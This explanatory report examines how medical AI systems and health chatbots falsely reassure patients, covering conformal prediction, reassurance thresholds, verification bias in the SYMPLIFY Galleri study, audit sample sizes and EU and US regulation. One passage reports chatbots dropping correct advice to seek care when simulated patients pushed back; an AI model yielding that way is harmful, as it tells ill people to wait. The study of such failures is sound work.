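Instead of declining to answer, a system can list every answer it can't rule out. A method called conformal prediction determines how long the list is. Developers take past cases with known answers and find the probability cut-off at which the list contains the right answer in, say, 90% of them. For new cases, the system lists every answer that meets that cut-off. For a symptom, the list might be "stay at home" alone, or "stay at home, or see a doctor within two days". The chatbot could reassure someone only if the list contained nothing urgent.

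On the Arabic and English exam questions, the lists of possible answers included the right one at the rate the method is designed to achieve, but they were informative only when the model was accurate. A weak model reaches that rate by listing most of the options, which isn't misleading but doesn't help the patient.

The promise also holds only on average across all users. If one person in 100 has an emergency, the lists could leave out "go to hospital" every time, contain the right advice for the other 99% of people, and still meet a 90% target. Developers can use past emergencies to set a separate cut-off, so that the lists include urgent care in, say, 95% of emergencies. This needs records of many real emergencies, and it will put urgent care on the list for more people who don't need it.

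### A higher standard for reassurance

Wrongly telling someone to wait does more harm than wrongly sending them for care, so it should require stronger evidence. If the threshold for acting is a 2% chance of danger, a chatbot should recommend care at that level and tell someone to wait only when it is about 98% sure that waiting is safe. This rule follows by argument from the threshold, while experiments show what happens when developers choose a threshold for the AI. In one experiment, breast radiologists found 81% of cancers alone and 75% with an AI set for ordinary screening, while the share of healthy women they correctly cleared rose from 67% to 86%. Taib and colleagues, whose readers missed more cancers when the AI did, recommend that developers allow for this effect when they set thresholds.

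Chatbots already cause many unnecessary visits, and a stricter standard, such as moving ChatGPT Health's cut-off further towards urgency, would cause more. Getting more information is a better way to meet a high standard, since ChatGPT Health gave needlessly urgent advice much less often when the message included test results. A chatbot that asks for a temperature or glucose reading before giving advice could reassure more healthy people and miss fewer ill ones, if people can take the reading.

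#### Saying what is missing and what would change the advice

A reassuring message should state what information the system lacked. A language model may not do this reliably by itself. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) added notes to 500 exam questions warning that clinical details might be missing or ambiguous. The models' stated confidence hardly changed, which may have been reasonable because the questions themselves were the same. When the researchers replaced the right option with "insufficient information" in a harder version, some models still chose wrong answers with high confidence. Developers can have the surrounding software list the missing facts instead of relying on the model to notice them.

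The message should also name what would change the advice, as good safety-netting does. For a sore throat, it might read:

> You can probably look after this at home. This advice is based only on what you typed, and nobody has looked at your throat or taken your temperature. If you struggle to breathe or can't swallow your own saliva, call an ambulance. If you are no better by Friday, phone your doctor.

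No experiment in this field has compared a message like this with an ordinary disclaimer, so both rules rest mainly on argument. The study of experts classifying blood cells gives some support for explaining the reasons for doubt, and the interviews with cancer patients suggest that specific instructions can bring people back. Zhou and colleagues' participants became more cautious but did not know what to do about it, so they needed the kind of instruction in the message's last two sentences. The drawback of such a message is its length, and listing every rare danger would hide the important ones and frighten people who are well.

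#### Keeping a warning

An AI system should keep its recommendation to seek care until the person supplies a clinical fact that lowers the risk. Simulations support this rule more directly than the others. Chatbots often dropped correct advice when simulated patients resisted it, and Mittal and colleagues' repairs made the Kenyan service keep its warnings. No study has yet tested whether real patients then go to hospital, and some will close the conversation and ask another chatbot.

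A system that never changes its advice would pass such a test, but it would be wrong whenever a patient reports a fact that should change the advice. Developers should therefore include cases in which the new fact justifies waiting, and measure both kinds of error. A model's rising confidence does not justify keeping its advice. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tended to become more confident in diagnoses they kept from one stage of a case to the next, whether or not those diagnoses were right. Reassurance should be easier to overturn than a warning. If someone has been told to rest and then mentions a stiff neck or a fainting spell, the chatbot should assess the risk again from the beginning.

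#### The cost in alarm

Telling patients that AI information is uncertain need not frighten them if someone takes responsibility for interpreting it. *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care* reports a randomised trial with surgical patients. One group heard that information from AI may be general or uncertain and that their clinicians were responsible for interpreting it. The other group had supportive conversations without this content. The first group ended up less uncertain about AI information and trusted the clinical team more. The effect on uncertainty was very large (d = -2.51), probably in part because the questions covered what patients had just been told.

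Someone who consults a chatbot at home usually has no clinical team to interpret the answer, so a statement of uncertainty should come with the phone number of a nurse or doctor they can call at that hour.

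## Finding patients who were wrongly reassured

Hospitals find out about false alarms through routine follow-up. When a flagged patient's scan or biopsy shows nothing, the doctor who ordered it usually hears within weeks. A patient with a low score goes home, and if that patient does have cancer, the diagnosis may come a year later at another hospital, from a doctor who doesn't know that an AI system was involved.

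Failing to trace patients who were wrongly reassured makes a test look better than it is. Test A flags 80 of every 100 ill people and misses 20. Suppose the hospital learns of all 80 but traces only 5 of the 20. It will calculate a sensitivity of 80/85, or 94%, when the true figure is 80%. The error in the residual risk is larger, because five known misses among 8,930 low results give a risk of 0.06%, about a quarter of the true 0.22%. Statisticians call this verification bias, because the test result affects whose health anyone verifies.

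A developer who searches harder for missed cases will report a lower sensitivity. The Galleri blood test had a sensitivity of 30.7% in the NHS-Galleri trial and 39.3% in PATHFINDER 2, another screening study, according to LabMedica's *Multi-Cancer Test Boosts Detection When Added to Standard Screening*. The difference could come from the participants or from how completely each study counted the cancers that followed a negative result.

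### Linking results to a registry

The most thorough way to count misses is to match everyone who took the test against national cancer and death registries. SYMPLIFY, an earlier study of the Galleri blood test, shows how much this can change the count. It covered 5,461 people in England and Wales whose general practitioners had referred them to hospital with possible symptoms of cancer. Doctors investigated them as usual, without using the blood test. Hospital staff looked up each person's diagnosis after three months, and again after nine if the case was still open. Jackson, Virdee and colleagues, in *Diagnostic Implications of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Testing*, then searched the cancer registries for diagnoses made within two years of each person joining.

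| | Hospital records, up to nine months | With registries, two years |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, cancer found | 244 | 272 |
| Flagged, no cancer found | 79 | 51 |
| Not flagged, cancer found | 124 | 237 |
| Not flagged, no cancer found | 5,014 | 4,901 |
| Share of flagged people with cancer | 75.5% | 84.2% |
| Sensitivity | 66.3% | 53.4% |
| Residual risk after a negative result | 2.4% | 4.6% |

Of the 79 people whose positive results had seemed to be false alarms, 28 turned out to have cancer, as did 113 of the 5,014 people whose negative results had seemed correct. Jackson and colleagues report that the share of flagged people who had cancer rose, but they do not report that sensitivity fell, which follows from the same counts. GRAIL, which makes the test, funded the study, and three authors are or were its employees.

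Some of the 113 people probably developed cancer after the blood test, so the two-year figures may overstate how many cancers the test missed. The median time from joining the study to the diagnosis of a late cancer was 405 days in the unflagged group and 120 days in the flagged group. Clinicians also reviewed whether each late cancer fitted the person's original symptoms, the clinic they had gone to, or the part of the body the blood test had pointed to. They judged that 27 of the 31 late cancers in the flagged group were related to the first visit, but only 33 of the 115 in the unflagged group.

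That comparison favours the test, since a cancer could be counted as related to the first visit because it matched the test's prediction, which was possible only if the test had made one. Jackson, Virdee and colleagues' *Long-term cancer registry follow-up*, a poster that lists the 28 flagged patients individually, shows that seven of the 27 related cancers were counted only for that reason. If those seven are not counted as related, the share is 20 of 31 (65%), still more than twice that in the other group (29%).

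Adding only the related cancers to the original count gives a sensitivity of about 63% and a residual risk of about 3.1%. The choice of count matters for patients because NICE recommends urgent referral at a risk of 3%. The residual risk after a negative result is below that level using hospital records alone (2.4%), almost exactly at it with the related cancers added, and well above it with every cancer found within two years added (4.6%).

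Registries also fill gaps in hospital records. Two of the 28 flagged patients had cancers dated to the day they joined the study, so the hospital's data had probably left out an existing diagnosis. The registries missed some cancers too, as 45 of the 533 appeared only in the hospital data.

Linkage requires identifiable records, legal permission to match them (SYMPLIFY's participants had consented) and years of waiting, during which the software may change. It also finds only conditions that a registry records. A death registry, for example, will show a fatal heart attack after a low chest pain score, but not one that the patient survived.

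### Other ways to look for misses

Screening programmes can count interval cancers, as MASAI did. This takes little work where a good registry exists, but programmes have to wait until the next round is due, and the count includes both tumours that the readers missed and tumours that grew afterwards.

Auditing a random sample is faster. The hospital randomly selects some patients with low results and investigates them as if the system had flagged them. This finds illness before symptoms appear, and the sample represents everyone with a low result because doctors' suspicions don't affect who gets checked. But after a low result from test A in the general population, staff would investigate about 450 people for each ill person they found. That is acceptable if the check is a second reading of a stored X-ray, but much harder to justify if it is a colonoscopy. A second reading costs less, but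 it finds only what is visible on the image.

Hospitals can reduce the number of investigations by checking a larger share of the patients whose scores are just below the cut-off. Suppose that 930 of the 8,930 people with low results have such scores, and that 15 of the 20 missed patients are among them. The hospital investigates all 930, plus a random tenth of the other 8,000. That takes 1,730 investigations instead of 8,930, and each ill person found in the random tenth counts as ten. The estimate is unbiased but varies widely between audits. In more than half of such audits, the random tenth will contain no ill people, and the hospital will estimate that the system missed 15 people when it actually missed 20.

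A hospital can also run the system silently before using it, recording the scores without showing them to anyone. Patients get their usual care, so a low score can't lead doctors to do less and then seem correct because nobody looked for the illness. The main drawback is delay, including for patients the system would have helped. A silent run also can't show how staff will respond to low scores, and it reveals a wrong score only if usual care finds the illness. In Storey and colleagues' NHS test of chest X-ray software, for example, experts reviewed the cases where the software and the radiologist disagreed, so the review could not reveal an abnormality that both had missed.

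In the last method, hospital staff check each late diagnosis to see whether an AI system gave that patient a low result in the previous year or two, and what happened next. This is cheap and can show why care failed. In the children's hospital study of missed sepsis, it showed that most of the missed children had set off the alert. But case review can't show how often false reassurance happens, because nobody knows how many cases never reached the reviewers. Hindsight also biases the review, since a tumour is easier to see on an old scan when the reviewer knows where it is. Mixing in old scans from healthy people helps reduce this bias. The hospital must also have stored every low result, with its date and the software version.

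### How many low results to check

If an audit of n randomly chosen people with low results finds no ill person, the true miss rate could still be above zero. The highest rate p that remains plausible is the one at which a clean audit would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

To show that fewer than 0.2% of people with a low result are ill, a hospital therefore has to check 1,500 people and find nobody ill. If it finds some, it needs a larger sample:

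| Ill people found | 95% upper limit on the miss rate | People to check for a limit of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 1,500 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 2,370 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 3,150 |

A system that meets the limit can easily fail the smallest audit. If the true rate is 0.1%, half the limit, 1,500 checks will find at least one ill person 78% of the time. A hospital that can do only 1,500 checks should expect an inconclusive result unless the system's true rate is far below the limit.

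The rule gives a different number if the miss rate means the share of ill people whom the system misses. Showing that this share is below 5% takes 60 ill people, all flagged by the system. Where 1% of people are ill, finding 60 means testing and investigating about 6,000 people. In both cases, the rule assumes that the investigation finds every ill person.

### What the rules require

#### Europe

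The European Union's AI Act classes AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device before it goes on sale. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, and stay aware of automation bias. A "no findings" label is more clearly an "output" than an alarm that never sounded. Article 14 also does not require anyone to check a sample of low-risk results.

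Article 14 does not yet apply to medical devices. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. They will apply to a separate list of uses, including emergency patient triage, from 2 December 2027. Both dates come from an amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026. It did not change the wording of Article 14, but it allows limits on that article and others for products whose own safety laws protect people at least as well. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify those limits.

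The AI Act's treatment of medical devices could change again. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the medical device rules and also amending the AI Act's list of product laws. Article 14 does not apply directly to products in Section B of that list. Until 2028, hospitals have a weaker duty to support their staff's knowledge of AI, and under the amended text this duty does not oblige them to guarantee any particular level.

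#### The United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device unless it meets several conditions. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding FDA guidance issued on 29 January, explains these conditions. Software that analyses a medical image is always a device, so the FDA oversees programs that mark tumours. Software that advises clinicians can be exempt if they can review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely mainly on them. Under the guidance, this exemption doesn't cover urgent decisions, when people have too little time to consider other information. The guidance's definition of automation bias includes omission errors, described as "failing to act because of not being prompted to do so".

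The 2026 guidance is looser than the 2022 version it replaced on software that gives a single recommendation. RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, quotes a warning in the 2022 version that people are more likely to accept a single output than a list of options. The 2026 passage on automation bias omits that warning. FDA now says it will not enforce device requirements for such software when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions.

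One example in the guidance is software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It would remain a regulated device if it predicted events in the next 24 hours. A ten-year heart risk score can therefore reach patients without FDA review, although it can falsely reassure a young smoker for years. The guidance recommends that software show clinicians any missing or unexpected input values, which would reveal some of the low scores that result from tests that were never done.

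#### Reporting harm

In Europe, the maker of a medical device must report serious incidents to the authorities, including any malfunction or decline in performance that led, even indirectly, to death or a serious worsening of someone's health. American manufacturers must report, usually within 30 days, when a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, and hospitals must also report deaths. Neither set of rules excludes missed cases, because a device that fails to flag an ill patient can contribute to a death. In Europe, though, it is less clear whether a miss counts as a malfunction if it falls within the error rate that the maker has declared. For example, a system with a declared sensitivity of 95% is working as described when it misses one ill person in 20.

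These duties begin when somebody connects the harm with the device. Karraz and Shahin argue that people will rarely make that connection through current incident reporting when the software has missed something. European law also requires manufacturers to actively collect data on how their devices perform after sale. That could include registry linkage or random audits, but the law requires neither. In the United States, if software falls under FDA's policy of not enforcing device requirements, its manufacturer would in practice not have to report harm.

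#### Where chatbots fall outside

Under FDA guidance, software that gives recommendations to patients rather than clinicians meets the definition of a device. In the United States and Europe, however, a product's status depends largely on the purpose its maker intends. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. If regulators accept that statement, the chatbot is not a medical device, and device rules on oversight and reporting do not apply to it, even when people use it to decide whether to go to hospital.

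Another part of the EU's AI Act partly fills this gap. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including serious harm to a person's health. But developers seldom learn what happened to someone who ended the conversation and stayed at home.

American rules may change. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how it should regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after they go on sale. Katten, a law firm, notes that monitoring may have to cover both the manufacturer's model and the general model it is built on, since an update to either could change which symptoms a chatbot says can wait. The FDA's paper contains 26 questions, and the agency had received hundreds of comments by November, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026).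 *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance.

Most methods for finding missed patients are hard to apply to a chatbot, because the company doesn't know who its users are and can't match them to a registry. The Portuguese study of Ada could follow people up because the symptom checker was part of a healthcare network's app, but it still lost track of half of them. Case review is easier, because a doctor who makes a late diagnosis can ask whether the patient got advice from a person or an app that the symptom could wait, and can save the conversation if the patient still has it.
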